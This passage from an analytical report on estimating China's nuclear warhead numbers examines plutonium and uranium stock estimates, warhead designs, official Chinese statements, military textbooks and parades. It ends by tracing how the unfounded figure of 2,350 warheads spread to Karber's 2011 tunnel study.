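By this estimate, the two plants had performed about 3.4 million SWU by 1987. Zhang subtracted 0.7 million for submarine and research reactors, nuclear tests, processing losses and the extra work of enriching recycled uranium. He also allowed for 50 kg of HEU that A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium programme, claimed to have received from China in 1982, though many Chinese experts doubt the story. The remaining 2.7 million SWU would have produced about 14 tonnes of HEU, give or take 3 tonnes. Most of this uncertainty is about how much usable uranium China left in the waste.

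The same method can produce large errors while a plant is new. In 1972 the DIA estimated that Heping could produce 750 to 2,950 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. Producing the upper figure would require more than five times the design capacity that Zhang later worked out.

### How the estimates have changed

*Estimating China's Production of Plutonium for Weapons* (Wright and Gronlund, 2003) estimated that China had produced a total of 2 to 5 tonnes. The range was wide because Wright and Gronlund had little good information about the power of the Guangyuan reactor, according to *New Estimates of Chinese Pu and HEU Production* (Wright, 2011).

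*China's HEU and Plutonium Production and Stocks* (Zhang, 2011) gave a much narrower range for the plutonium stock, 1.8 ± 0.5 tonnes. Six years later Zhang raised his estimate to 2.9 ± 0.6 tonnes, mainly because he had found that a reactor was more than twice as powerful as analysts had thought. The two ranges meet only at 2.3 tonnes, because the earlier margin of error allowed for many small uncertainties but not for such a large error in reactor power. His estimate for highly enriched uranium changed proportionally less, from 16 ± 4 tonnes to 14 ± 3.

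*China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons*, published by the Institute for Science and International Security in October 2025, lists eight estimates of the plutonium stock, from 1.8 to 4.7 tonnes. It leaves out the two lowest, which assumed low-power reactors, and averages the rest to get 3.35 tonnes. But the highest figure is an upper limit rather than a best guess, and without it the average falls to about 3.1. The institute also suspects that some analysts have overestimated how many days the reactors operated. Zhang's 2.9 tonnes is still a reasonable central estimate, but the true figure could easily be half a tonne higher or lower.

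### Dividing by the amount per warhead

Outsiders estimate the amount of plutonium in a Chinese warhead from figures for other countries' weapons. The United States used about 6 kg in its first nuclear test in 1945 and has since disclosed that 4 kg is enough for a weapon. One British design of the 1950s used 2.25 kg of plutonium with 1.4 kg of HEU. The Institute for Science and International Security therefore uses a range of 2 to 6 kg, though it is sceptical of both extremes. The table shows Zhang's estimate of China's plutonium stock divided by three amounts in that range.

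| Plutonium stock | 6 kg per warhead | 4 kg per warhead | 2 kg per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 tonnes (low end) | 383 | 575 | 1,150 |
| 2.9 tonnes (central) | 483 | 725 | 1,450 |
| 3.5 tonnes (high end) | 583 | 875 | 1,750 |

The warhead estimate depends more on the plutonium assumed per warhead than on the size of the stock. Moving from the low to the high end of Zhang's error range for the stock raises the estimate by about half, while lowering the assumed amount per warhead from 6 kg to 2 kg triples it.

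Some of these cells are hard to reconcile with an arsenal of 620 warheads. If China has 2.9 tonnes of plutonium and uses some in every warhead, each can contain at most 4.7 kg on average. Kristensen and colleagues think the same stock might support 1,000 warheads, which would lower the limit to 2.9 kg. China also presumably keeps some plutonium in reserve or in processing. If that share is 20 percent, the low end of the institute's assumption, the limit for 1,000 warheads falls to 2.3 kg.

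China's uranium stock also limits how many warheads it could build. China's fourth nuclear test, of a missile warhead, used a core with 25 kg of HEU, according to information uncovered by investigators of Khan's smuggling network. At that rate, a stock of 14 tonnes would make 560 warheads. Zhang's allowance for nuclear tests works out at about 17 kg per test, which would give 840 warheads, and 10 kg per warhead would give 1,400. If China built two-stage warheads that need both materials, the total would depend on which material ran out first. China would run out of plutonium after 725 warheads if each used 4 kg of plutonium and 17 kg of HEU, but would run out of uranium after 560 if each used 2 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of HEU.

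None of these results shows how many warheads China has built. By Zhang's count, China had about 290 in 2019, although its plutonium stock would have allowed 725 at 4 kg each. About 1.7 tonnes of plutonium would have been outside warheads, some of it for more than thirty years. The number of warheads the stock allowed did not change when China began its build-up, so it could not have given any warning.

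This also answers a question that the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, raised about the panel's figures for January 2024. The plutonium estimate had stayed at 2.9 tonnes for three years while estimates of the arsenal rose by 60 to 100 warheads a year. These estimates are compatible because the panel's plutonium figure includes both material already in warheads and material available for new ones. At 4 kg each, the 330 warheads added since 2019 would have taken 1.3 tonnes from the unused part of the stock.

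A ceiling is also only as reliable as the stock estimate behind it. The plutonium stock that Zhang estimated in 2011 would have supported 450 warheads at 4 kg each, but by 2024 the Nuclear Notebook put the arsenal at about 500.

### The higher estimates

Swegle and Yeaw (2021), in *China's Historical Plutonium Production*, accepted Zhang's reactor power and his history of the 1970s, but estimated that China had made 5.2 tonnes of plutonium rather than his 3.45. Both figures are before deductions for tritium, losses and tests. For the 1980s, they assumed that both reactors stayed at their 1979 peak instead of halving their output, which adds about 1.1 tonnes, and that Guangyuan ran until the end of 1987 instead of August 1984, which adds about 0.7.

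Swegle and Yeaw are right that Zhang had no production records to support a cut of exactly half. But he did have a history of the Jiuquan plant, according to which output fell rapidly after 1980, and China was cutting uranium production for weapons at the same time. For Guangyuan, Swegle and Yeaw cite two sources that date the end of military production to 1987 or 1988. They acknowledge that the reactor might have closed earlier while a nearby plant kept separating plutonium from its used fuel. They present their total as an upper limit, and it is more convincing as a limit than as a best estimate.

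They calculated that 5.2 tonnes of plutonium would be enough for 810 warheads at 6.4 kg each, the amount in the Nagasaki bomb, or 1,300 at 4 kg each. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, gives their range as 860 to 1,300, but 860 is their result for Zhang's smaller stock.

In an older Russian estimate, Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, and Tatiana Anichkina put plutonium production higher, at 6.3 to 9.2 tonnes. They assumed, based on claims by unnamed Russian scientists, that the Guangyuan reactor had a power of 850 megawatts and might have made plutonium until 2009. Swegle and Yeaw pointed out that the claimed output of 280 kg a year would have required the reactor to run at full power every day, without stopping for maintenance or refuelling.

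James Howe, an American analyst, gave the highest estimate of existing material in a 2019 video presentation, saying China had enough for 3,878 warheads. Schneider repeats the number without saying what stock or amount per warhead Howe used. Zhang's estimate of 2.9 tonnes of plutonium would provide 0.75 kg for each of those warheads, less than half the 1.6 kg in a small British weapon of the 1950s. At 4 kg each, they would require 15.5 tonnes, well above even the Russian estimate. Howe must have assumed a far larger stock, far less plutonium per warhead, or many weapons made from uranium alone. The claim that China hides 3,000 warheads in tunnels requires similar assumptions.

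### Warhead designs

China's newer warheads are much smaller than its early ones. Zhang's book *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapons Development and Testing* covers the designs China had tested by 1996, when it stopped declared testing. *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability* (Schneider, 2026) summarises the book's figures for two of them. The "535", tested in 1992 for the DF-31 missile, weighed 210 kg and had a yield of 425 kilotons. A later design for the DF-41 weighed 95 kg and had a yield of 95 kilotons. Zhang named it the "5×5" because he did not know its Chinese name.

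Both designs use boosting, in which a little deuterium and tritium gas inside the primary fuses and releases neutrons that split more of the plutonium. Boosting produces the same explosion from less plutonium, which would favour the right-hand columns of the table above. But Schneider's summary gives no plutonium content for either warhead, and a light warhead can still contain a lot of fissile material, because designers can save weight by using more of it and less conventional explosive. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks China did this with the 25 kg uranium core.

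According to Schneider, Zhang reports that designers could lower the yield of the 535 by reducing or removing the HEU in its secondary. A low-yield version would save uranium but still need a full plutonium primary.

Boosted warheads also need tritium, which decays by about 5.5 percent a year. Zhang assumes 4 to 8 grams per warhead and calculates that two Canadian-built power reactors in China could supply 260 grams a year. That would replace the tritium that decays each year in roughly 600 to 1,200 warheads. A much larger arsenal might need another source, and the Pentagon reported in 2024 that China was expanding its tritium production.

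### The June 2020 event

New nuclear tests could help China develop primaries that use less plutonium. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a test with a nuclear yield on 22 June 2020 and of preparing others with yields of hundreds of tons. China's ambassador to the United Nations in Vienna called the accusation groundless.

The organisation that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty detected two small seismic events near the Lop Nur test site that day. It said it could not determine their cause with confidence because they were far below the 500-ton yield its network is meant to identify. Kristensen and colleagues report that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic institute, could not rule out a small earthquake.

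Christopher Yeaw, who co-wrote the higher plutonium estimate and is now an assistant secretary of state, gave the event's magnitude as 2.75, which he said would correspond to a 10-ton nuclear explosion in solid rock. An explosion in a large cavity shakes the ground less, by a factor of 20 to 40 or more according to Yeaw, so the yield could have been 200 to 400 tons. The larger figure assumes China used such a cavity, which the seismic signal does not show. US officials may have other intelligence but have not published it. Even a confirmed test would not reveal how much plutonium the device used or how many copies China has built.

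### New plutonium and uranium

China's most likely new source of weapons plutonium is a pair of CFR-600 fast breeder reactors at Xiapu in Fujian province. They are designed to make more plutonium than they consume once they run on plutonium fuel. Much of the new plutonium forms in a "blanket" of uranium around the core. If operators remove the blanket after a short time, its plutonium is of higher quality than weapons require.

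China has not published how much plutonium it expects its two breeder reactors to produce. The Institute for Science and International Security scaled down the design figure for a French breeder twice as powerful and got 165 kg a year per reactor. An estimate based on a smaller Japanese reactor gave 130 kg. The two reactors would together produce 260 to 330 kg a year, enough for 65 to 82 warheads at 4 kg each. China could stretch the supply by up to 75 percent by mixing in lower-grade plutonium.

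These figures assume that both reactors run at full power. The first began low-power operation in mid-2023. *Pentagon Says Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Still Growing* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the Pentagon considered it complete by the end of 2024. But at the start of 2026, Kristensen and colleagues could not tell whether it was supplying electricity. China's earlier experimental breeder was connected to the grid for 26 hours in 2011 and not at all in the next two years.

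China says the CFR-600s are purely civilian. Its 2018 agreement with Russia, which supplies the first reactor's fuel, bans any military use of that reactor's products but covers only that reactor. The Pentagon has noted that China described the project as a "national defense investment project". Some experts doubt the military explanation because they consider breeders an inefficient way to make weapons plutonium. The institute disagrees because the blanket plutonium would be a cheap by-product of generating electricity.

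China would also have to extract the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. Its pilot civilian plant at Jiuquan opened in 2010 with a design capacity of about 500 kg of plutonium a year, but had separated only 25.4 kg by the end of 2015. China is building three larger plants at Jinta, in Gansu province, and has finished the first. That plant was originally due to open in 2020, and later in 2025. The second should follow before 2030 and the third in the early 2030s.

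The first Jinta plant alone could separate about two tonnes of plutonium a year from the used fuel of ordinary power stations. China is unlikely to put this lower-grade plutonium in warheads, because it would have to adapt its designs and the warheads might be less reliable. But a large civilian stock would make it harder for outsiders to tell how much plutonium was available for weapons. China's voluntary reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency would have helped, but China stopped submitting them shortly before the new plants could have made them important.

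*How Much Nuclear Weapons Material Might China Make*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC) in the United States, introduced a projection by Zhang that China could have material for thousands more bombs by 2030. Zhang estimated what civilian plants could produce, and several of those plants are now years late.

The old Guangyuan reactor is a more speculative source. The Institute for Science and International Security examined 19 thermal satellite images from 2014 to 2024 and found heat at the reactor in all of them, though only weakly in one. The institute suggested that China might have run the reactor or prepared to restart it, but that the heat might also come from radioactive graphite in the core. Seventeen of the images also showed heat at a former metallurgical plant on the site, so the heat at the reactor is weak evidence that it was working.

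Uranium is much easier to replace than plutonium. In 2016 China's civilian enrichment plants already had a capacity of 5.4 million SWU a year. If China converted all that capacity to weapon-grade production, it could match its 14-tonne weapons stock of HEU in about six months. It also reportedly began operating two large centrifuge plants in 2023, at Emeishan and Lanzhou. This supports Zhang's December 2026 view that fissile material limits the build-up less than people often assume. Plutonium is the tighter limit, but China could ease it by using more uranium in its weapons.

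Limits on nuclear material can still rule out some forecasts. Richard Fisher, an American analyst, has projected that China will have 6,328 to 8,260 warheads by 2035. Even at 2 kg of plutonium per warhead, the lower figure would require 12.7 tonnes. The highest stock on the institute's list, plus ten years of output from both breeders at full power, comes to 8 tonnes. To reach even the lower figure, China would need large undiscovered sources of plutonium or thousands of warheads that used none.

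### The warhead factories

China must also turn the material into finished weapons. In December 2025 The Washington Post reported that satellite-image research had found sweeping upgrades since 2019 across a network of warhead plants. Kristensen and colleagues cite two 2025 studies by the imagery analyst Renny Babiarz that show new and improved buildings at Pingtong and Zitong. Pingtong is thought to make plutonium pits, the cores of a warhead's first stage, and Zitong is thought to make and assemble other weapon parts.

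The construction is consistent with a growing arsenal, but the images don't show how many pits the factories make. China may also need better factories to take apart old warheads and reuse their plutonium. In a 2020 study of Pingtong, Babiarz concluded that the expansion there would help with both pit production and plutonium recovery.

Schneider sees a contradiction between this construction and the Pentagon's statement that warhead production slowed in 2024. He cites the figures from Howe and from Swegle and Yeaw to argue that a shortage of material cannot explain the slowdown. A shortage could explain it if Zhang's central estimate of 2.9 tonnes of plutonium is right. If China keeps 20 percent of that outside weapons and uses 4 kg in each warhead, it has enough for 580 warheads, close to the current estimate of 620. To build more, it might have to wait for new plutonium, recycle old warheads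 or change its designs. The slowdown could also reflect rebuilding at the factories or a lack of missiles ready for new warheads, and no public evidence favours one explanation over the others.

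## Chinese statements and military writings as evidence

Chinese officials have never published the size of the country's nuclear arsenal, but they have written a good deal about what the weapons are for and how the force would operate. Analysts have tried to infer the arsenal's size from these texts.

### The smallest arsenal of the five

Chinese officials came closest to giving a number on 27 April 2004, when the Foreign Ministry wrote in a fact sheet on nuclear disarmament that, among the nuclear-weapon states, China had carried out the fewest tests, 45 between 1964 and 1996, and possessed "the smallest nuclear arsenal". In diplomacy, that term means the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-armed: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Outsiders thought that Britain had about 200 warheads, the fewest of the other four. Jeffrey Lewis therefore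 inferred in *How Many Chinese Nuclear Weapons Redux 3* (Arms Control Wonk, 2005) that China had fewer than 200.

This inference was bold because the usual estimate was still about 400. A year later, Kristensen and his co-authors halved that estimate, mainly because of US statements. The fact sheet is valuable support for their revision because it came from Beijing, while nearly every other figure for China depended on US intelligence.

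China's earlier claim to have the smallest arsenal of the five nuclear-weapon states was imprecise. Chinese officials knew their own total but may have had only a public figure for Britain's, and the two governments may not have counted the same weapons. As Kristensen pointed out in *Nuclear Arms Racing in the Post-Cold War Era*, Britain's defence secretary, Des Browne, told Parliament in May 2007 that Britain had the smallest stockpile of the five. Both claims could be true if Britain's arsenal had shrunk or China's had grown in the meantime. Otherwise, one government was wrong or they were using different definitions.

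China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has since dropped the claim that China has the smallest arsenal. Its April 2026 report to the NPT review conference, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), repeats that China has conducted the fewest tests, but on arsenal size it says only that China's force is "nowhere near" that of the United States or Russia. The change is consistent with China's arsenal having outgrown Britain's and France's, which outsiders already believed.

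### A minimum without a number

Most other official statements are even less useful to estimators. China published ten white papers on national defence between 1998 and 2019. The 2010 edition contains a rough outline of the stages of nuclear alert, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Nuclear Overview*. The 2019 edition gives almost no detail about nuclear forces except that the Rocket Force had commissioned the DF-26, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control*.

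In January 2022, a few months after analysts found the silo fields, the Foreign Ministry's arms control chief, Fu Cong, denied that China was dramatically expanding its nuclear capabilities. Chinese officials have since called the Pentagon's annual claims exaggerated or sensationalised, according to Kristensen and colleagues, but have not denied building the silos. The Nuclear Notebook's estimate rose from about 350 warheads in 2021 to about 500 in 2024. If that is even roughly right, Fu's denial was misleading, though he gave no number and could reply that the growth was not dramatic.

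China's fullest recent statement of its nuclear policy is the November 2025 white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025). In it, the government promised to keep its nuclear capabilities "at the minimum level required for national security" and never to join an arms race in spending, quantity or scale. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) called the white paper the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in some 20 years. Liang (2026) observed in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* that the white paper contains no quantitative requirements.

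China has never defined how large a minimum force is or what would count as an arms race. At the 2026 NPT conference, the Chinese diplomat Xu Feng said that China had "always" kept its forces at the minimum level, according to CCTV+'s *UN-Nuclear Disarmament/Chinese Envoy* (2026). If so, the minimum was about 200 warheads in 2006 and is about 620 today. The ministry also submitted a report to the conference, the first since 2021 according to Amber Wang of the *South China Morning Post*. Officials wrote there that China had "continuously assessed" threats from abroad while keeping to the minimum, which implies that the minimum can rise.

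The table compares four official claims with outside estimates from about the same time.

| Chinese claim | Outside estimate of warheads | Arsenals the claim would rule out, if true |
|---|---|---|
| 2004: smallest of the five | 400, cut to 200 in 2006 | More than about 200 |
| 2022: no dramatic expansion | 350 in 2021, 410 in 2023 | Unclear |
| 2025: minimum level required | 600 | None |
| 2026: nowhere near the US or Russia | 620 | Several thousand |

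The two comparisons with other countries are informative because outsiders know roughly how many warheads those countries have. Readers can only guess what "dramatic" or "minimum" means in the two claims about China alone.

The white paper is more useful on the kind of force China is building. It listed early warning, command and control, missile penetration, rapid response and survivability as areas of improvement. Rust, working from the Chinese text, took this as a tacit acknowledgement that China was upgrading and expanding its arsenal. Liang was more cautious, noting that the list did not confirm the Pentagon's claim that China wants to be able to launch its missiles before incoming ones land.

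China has also shown foreigners physical evidence of restraint. In March 2026 it took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to the 816 nuclear facility in Chongqing, which it had stopped building when the work was 85 percent complete. The visit supported the claim that China once cut back its weapons programme, but it provided no evidence about what China has built since 2020.

Beijing was no more specific before Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Zhang (2026) writes in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen* that Trump wanted to discuss "denuclearization", while Beijing announced an exchange of views on "promoting strategic stability".

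### How many warheads are enough?

China's early leaders spoke more freely about the size of its nuclear force than their successors do. In 1957 Zhou Enlai, China's first premier, said the force "should not be large", according to a December 2026 article by Hui Zhang that relies on Chinese-language sources. A year later Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. Hui Zhang thinks General Zhang Aiping, who returned in 1975 to run the defence science programme, best expressed the leaders' standard, which was a reliable capacity to strike back.

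These remarks help explain why China built so few weapons for so long. They also undercut the assumption in the Defense Intelligence Agency's 1974 study that Chinese leaders would not tolerate a small, vulnerable force. But an analyst cannot turn the standard into a warhead total without knowing how many weapons an enemy could destroy or intercept:

warheads needed = warheads that must arrive ÷ (share that survives a first strike × share that gets past defences)

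Suppose that Chinese leaders want ten warheads to reach their targets. If 10 percent of the force would survive an attack and half of the survivors would get past missile defences, China would need 200 warheads. If better defences let only 16 percent of the survivors through, it would need 625. These numbers are invented, but they show that leaders could triple the arsenal while still wanting only ten warheads to reach their targets. With the first pair of percentages, getting Mao's four bombs to their targets would require a force of 80.

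The formula counts only warheads that can reach a given adversary. Zhang writes that in 2019 most of China's roughly 290 warheads were on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. The arsenal could therefore have been too small against the United States, the country that worried Beijing most, even if its total looked sufficient.

### What the military textbooks cover

Chinese military textbooks contain much more about operations than about numbers of weapons. The best known on nuclear matters is *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a 2004 manual for the missile force, which China called the Second Artillery until 2015. It describes how missile units would prepare and carry out a nuclear counterstrike. *The Science of Military Strategy* is a broader textbook for officers. The Academy of Military Science wrote the 2013 edition and the National Defense University the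 2020 edition.

Kristensen and colleagues list six stages of nuclear alert that analysts have reconstructed from Chinese writings of this kind. The force begins at day-to-day readiness. In the next three stages, missile bases speed up launch preparations and tighten security, move to maximum readiness, and then give designated commanders authority to launch once a formal order arrives. In the fifth, a preparatory order sets the precise timing and sends mobile launchers to their sites. In the sixth, the Central Military Commission issues the launch order.

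Official statements support the general outline. The Foreign Ministry wrote in 2026 that the force keeps a "moderate" level of alert in normal times, that the commission raises it under nuclear threat, and that a counterstrike follows an attack. The outline also fits the US judgement that China stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles. Because the three kinds of source broadly agree, analysts can be fairly confident about the peacetime posture. They can use it to judge how many warheads China deploys, but not how many it owns, because a country could store 200 warheads or 2,000 under the same procedures.

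The texts are harder to interpret on launching under attack. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* discussed firing once China had confirmed that enemy nuclear missiles were on their way but before they exploded. The Pentagon believes China is moving towards this posture, which Chinese writers call "early warning counterstrike". In a November 2021 exercise, umpires told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of an evacuation. It is unclear from the published account whether the battalion had nuclear or conventional missiles.

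Even if China were confirmed to have moved to launch on warning, an estimator could not infer from this whether to expect a larger arsenal. China would need more missiles ready to fire, and probably more warheads mounted on them. But if it could count on launching before an attack arrived, more of its force would be usable, so it would need fewer weapons to guarantee the same retaliation.

Chinese military textbooks may describe a force that does not exist yet. The people who write them teach officers what the military should be able to do, and do not decide how many missiles to buy. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, which the China Aerospace Studies Institute translated in 2022, calls for the "organic integration" of nuclear counterattack and conventional strike. The phrase is consistent with missiles like the DF-26, which can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads,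 but it does not show what share of the launchers has nuclear warheads.

In 2024 the Pentagon judged that China could soon put a lower-yield warhead on the DF-26, citing Chinese military writings, defence industry publications and official media commentary. Kristensen and colleagues agree that China could do this, possibly with a design it has already tested. But publications like these can show only that Chinese specialists are interested in such a weapon, not that China has made any.

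### Motives as a guide to size

Analysts who cannot find a warhead count in Chinese texts can still try to work out what Chinese leaders want and predict how many weapons that would take, but they disagree about the leaders' motives.

Hui Zhang argues that the size of the force has always followed the leaders' view of their main adversary. In 1965, when China faced both superpowers, it planned to develop four types of missile in eight years. The DF-2A was for the Soviet Far East and US bases in South Korea and Taiwan, the DF-3 for Soviet cities and US bases in Japan and the Philippines, the DF-4 for Guam and Moscow, and the DF-5 for the continental United States. After border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969, China concentrated on the Soviet threat. It rushed the DF-3's warhead into production before testing it, and the military proposed tactical nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet invasion.

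By the 1980s China could strike back at Soviet cities, and it stopped building weapons and producing fissile material. It had almost no way to retaliate against the United States, but by then the two countries were close to being allies. According to Zhang, Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011 and settled the scale of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. Beijing's chief worry was that US weapons could destroy most of China's small force and that missile defences could stop the rest.

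Zhang's argument has the strength of explaining both the long pause and the later growth with one rule, but it is weaker as a forecasting method. An analyst who applied the rule in 2011 would have expected a larger force but could not have worked out how large, or that China would start building the silos nine years later. Zhang also published the argument when the silos already existed, so it did not predict them.

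The same logic can lead to the opposite conclusion, as it did in a May 2020 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2020). The commentary argued that China had always planned for the worst case, so its existing force was sufficient even as relations with Washington deteriorated. It judged that enough Chinese weapons would survive an all-out war for an effective counterstrike. That may have been right, but builders had started work at Yumen two months earlier, and China's leaders evidently wanted a larger force.

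The political scientists Taylor Fravel, Henrik Hiim and Magnus Trøan largely share Zhang's view of the motive. They argued in 2023 that US strategy was driving the expansion, because US missile defences and precise conventional weapons had made China doubt that it could retaliate. Kristensen and colleagues cite them to support the narrower point that new silos and launch drills need not mean a more aggressive policy. China could want both to disperse its missiles or fire them quickly in a crisis, without intending to fire first.

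Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, is less sure that the old goal survives. In a 2024 Carnegie study of the build-up's political causes, he wrote that the expansion, the interest in launching under attack and the stated aim of a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system" raised urgent questions about whether China still wanted only nuclear stability with the United States. If leaders want a bigger arsenal partly for political weight, calculations about surviving warheads will not predict where they stop. New Paradigms Forum's *Thinking About China's Nuclear Weapons Policy* lists a similar motive among four, the belief that a great power must have a great power's arsenal.

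In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) explains why the Chinese and American governments can disagree about whether the same build-up is aggressive. To judge this, according to Zhao, mainstream Chinese analysts ask whether a state would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war. Neither test depends on the number of warheads, so a Chinese official can sincerely call a fast-growing arsenal restrained. American strategists tend to expect any nuclear power to use its arsenal for coercion, so they find an unexplained expansion alarming.

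Many US officials predict that China's nuclear arsenal will match that of the United States, and Schneider collects several examples. On 30 September 2025 President Trump told American generals that China would be equal in nuclear weapons in five years. In 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that the United States could soon face two nuclear peers. The same year Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary who accused China of a nuclear test, described a Chinese effort to build an arsenal close to those of the United States and Russia.

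For Trump's forecast to come true, China would have to go from 600 warheads in 2025 to the American stockpile of about 3,700 in 2030, adding 620 a year. The largest annual rise in recent editions of the Nuclear Notebook is about 100, and the latest is 20. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that the expansion will produce parity. In reviewing earlier claims of this kind, they noted that Lieutenant General Thomas Bussiere, then deputy head of Strategic Command, had said the military did not treat the comparison as "purely a numbers game" and also considered which weapons were fielded and ready. That is a reasonable way to compare military power, but it makes "parity" almost useless for predicting how many warheads China will have.

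So far the size of the arsenal does not show which of the other readings is right, because a force of 1,000 warheads in 2030 would be consistent with fear of US missile defences, a wish for political weight, or both. US policy may offer a better test. Zhang expects the extent of the build-up to depend heavily on what the United States builds, both missile defences and weapons for attacking Chinese forces. If the United States abandoned Golden Dome, its planned missile shield with interceptors in space, and China kept building at the same rate, his explanation would look weaker. Kristensen and colleagues think several motives contributed, including prestige and a better balance between mobile missiles and silos. The public evidence gives no good reason to choose only one.

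### Parades as disclosure

China reveals more about its weapons in parades than in white papers. In its 2026 report to the NPT conference, the Foreign Ministry listed the military parade of 3 September 2025 as a transparency measure. It said China had shown its land, sea and air nuclear forces together for the first time, and named five missiles: the air-launched JL-1, the submarine-launched JL-3, the DF-61, the DF-5C and a new type of DF-31.

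The canister marked "DF-31BJ" was probably the most useful item for estimators, and no white paper has affected a calculation of China's potential arsenal as much. If the J does stand for the Chinese word for a silo, the army chose to reveal which missile is meant for silos. Most analysts had expected the DF-41, which may carry three warheads compared with the DF-31's one. Across 320 silos, that difference would amount to 640 warheads, more than the whole estimated stockpile.

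The label is not conclusive. Officials did not explain it, and in the NPT report they called the missile only a "new-type" DF-31. The vehicle may have been a loader rather than a launcher. Three months later, the Pentagon described the missiles in the silos as "DF-31 class" without specifying the DF-31B, which suggests it was not certain either. China could also put more than one type of missile in the silo fields.

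Other exhibits were more ambiguous. The DF-61's launcher looked identical to the DF-41's, and Kristensen and colleagues could not tell which of the two they had found in a March 2026 image of the brigade that apparently supplied the parade vehicles. China also displayed a conventional missile marked DF-26D, the first time it had publicly given a version of the DF-26 a letter. If the letters follow the pattern of the older DF-21, the A version is nuclear, the C version conventional and the D version anti-ship. This would suggest that the DF-26 has separate nuclear and conventional versions, but it would not show how many of each China has.

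China chooses what foreigners see at a military parade, and its army has an interest in looking strong. Observers also cannot tell whether a canister contains a working missile. A parade can therefore show that a type of weapon probably exists and that China has at least as many vehicles as it displayed, such as the 16 DF-41 launchers in 2019. It does not show how many more vehicles China has, or how many warheads.

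### Three thousand miles of tunnels

In December 2009 China's army announced that the Second Artillery had built 3,000 miles (4,800 km) of tunnels, half of them in the previous 15 years, according to a *Wall Street Journal* column quoted by China Digital Times. The column was about Phillip Karber, a Georgetown University professor whom the Pentagon had commissioned in 2008 to study the tunnels. In 2011 Karber and his students produced a study suggesting that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear weapons, when most estimates were in the low hundreds.

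Karber reasonably asked why China needed so many tunnels if it had only about 300 warheads. A tunnel's length does not show what is inside it, so he needed other evidence for the number of warheads. On a slide for a Washington seminar on 26 September 2011, he listed several Chinese blog posts as "Chinese statements on nuclear weapons". Some of them discussed a figure of 2,350 warheads. In an email defending the estimate, he wrote that that number had reportedly come from a leaked Chinese army document in 1995.

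Gregory Kulacki, a China specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, and Jeffrey Lewis traced the number back through earlier publications. Lewis had already followed it to an online essay by a student in Singapore in 2004, according to Acton (2011), in *The "Underground Great Wall"*. Kulacki later went to Hong Kong to find the magazine article on which the essay was supposedly based, then found an earlier American article in a library at Caltech. The table combines the accounts in Kulacki (2011), in *The Sources of Karber's Sources*, and Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011).

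| Date | Where the claim appeared | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| October 1986 | *Navy International*, a British journal | About 1,230 warheads by 1986, from the US naval officer Bradley Hahn |
| 1 September 1995 | *Zhengming*, a Hong Kong magazine | An estimated 1,245 warheads by 1985 |
| 15 September 1995 | *The Trend*, its sister magazine | The 2,350 figure, under the pen name "Counter Left" |
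| Mid-1990s | Usenet, an early internet forum | A mathematics professor's summary, and another user's invented list of nuclear plants |
| Later | Essay by "Yang Zheng", the Singapore student | Text copied from the Usenet discussion |
| By 2011 | Chinese blogs | Questions about whether the numbers were true |
| September 2011 | Karber's slide | "Chinese statements on nuclear weapons" |

Kulacki and Lewis established the link to Hahn by comparing the texts. Hahn had divided the arsenal into 44 percent bombs, 34 percent strategic missiles, 20 percent tactical missiles and 2 percent mines. The shares in *The Trend* were 40, 34, 25 and 1 percent. Both articles also credited China with 250 nuclear-capable Qiang-5 attack aircraft. The *Zhengming* article dated from 1995, but its count stopped in 1985 at almost the same number as Hahn's. One of the Chinese bloggers on Karber's slide had quoted Hahn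 by name, so Karber's team could have found the connection.

Hahn derived his figure largely by assuming that China made an average of 70 warheads a year. He put the total at about 875 at the start of 1981, and five more years at that rate gives 1,225, almost exactly his figure for 1986. The supposedly secret Chinese number therefore seems to have started with an American's assumption about production. Hahn did attribute some of his information to Chinese sources, but Lewis suspected that some of them had been joking with him.

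Lewis and Kulacki gave conflicting accounts of whether the article in *The Trend* claimed a leaked army document as its source. Lewis wrote that it did not and that the mathematics professor had introduced the mistake, while Kulacki wrote that it did. The article was unreliable either way, since it credited China with six Xia-class missile submarines, when China had built only one, and with undetected nuclear tests in Sichuan.

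Karber revised the slide, but the new version still attributed the 2,350 figure to "PRC '95 data". Kulacki (2011), in *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue*, found that its new reference was another blog post, whose first sentence credited *The Trend*. Karber told *The Washington Post* that neither he nor anyone else in arms control had any idea how many weapons China really had. Analysts were uncertain, but 300 and 3,000 were not equally plausible. The Federation of American Scientists calculated that 3,000 thermonuclear warheads would need 9 to 12 tonnes of plutonium, at least three times Zhang's later estimate of China's stock.

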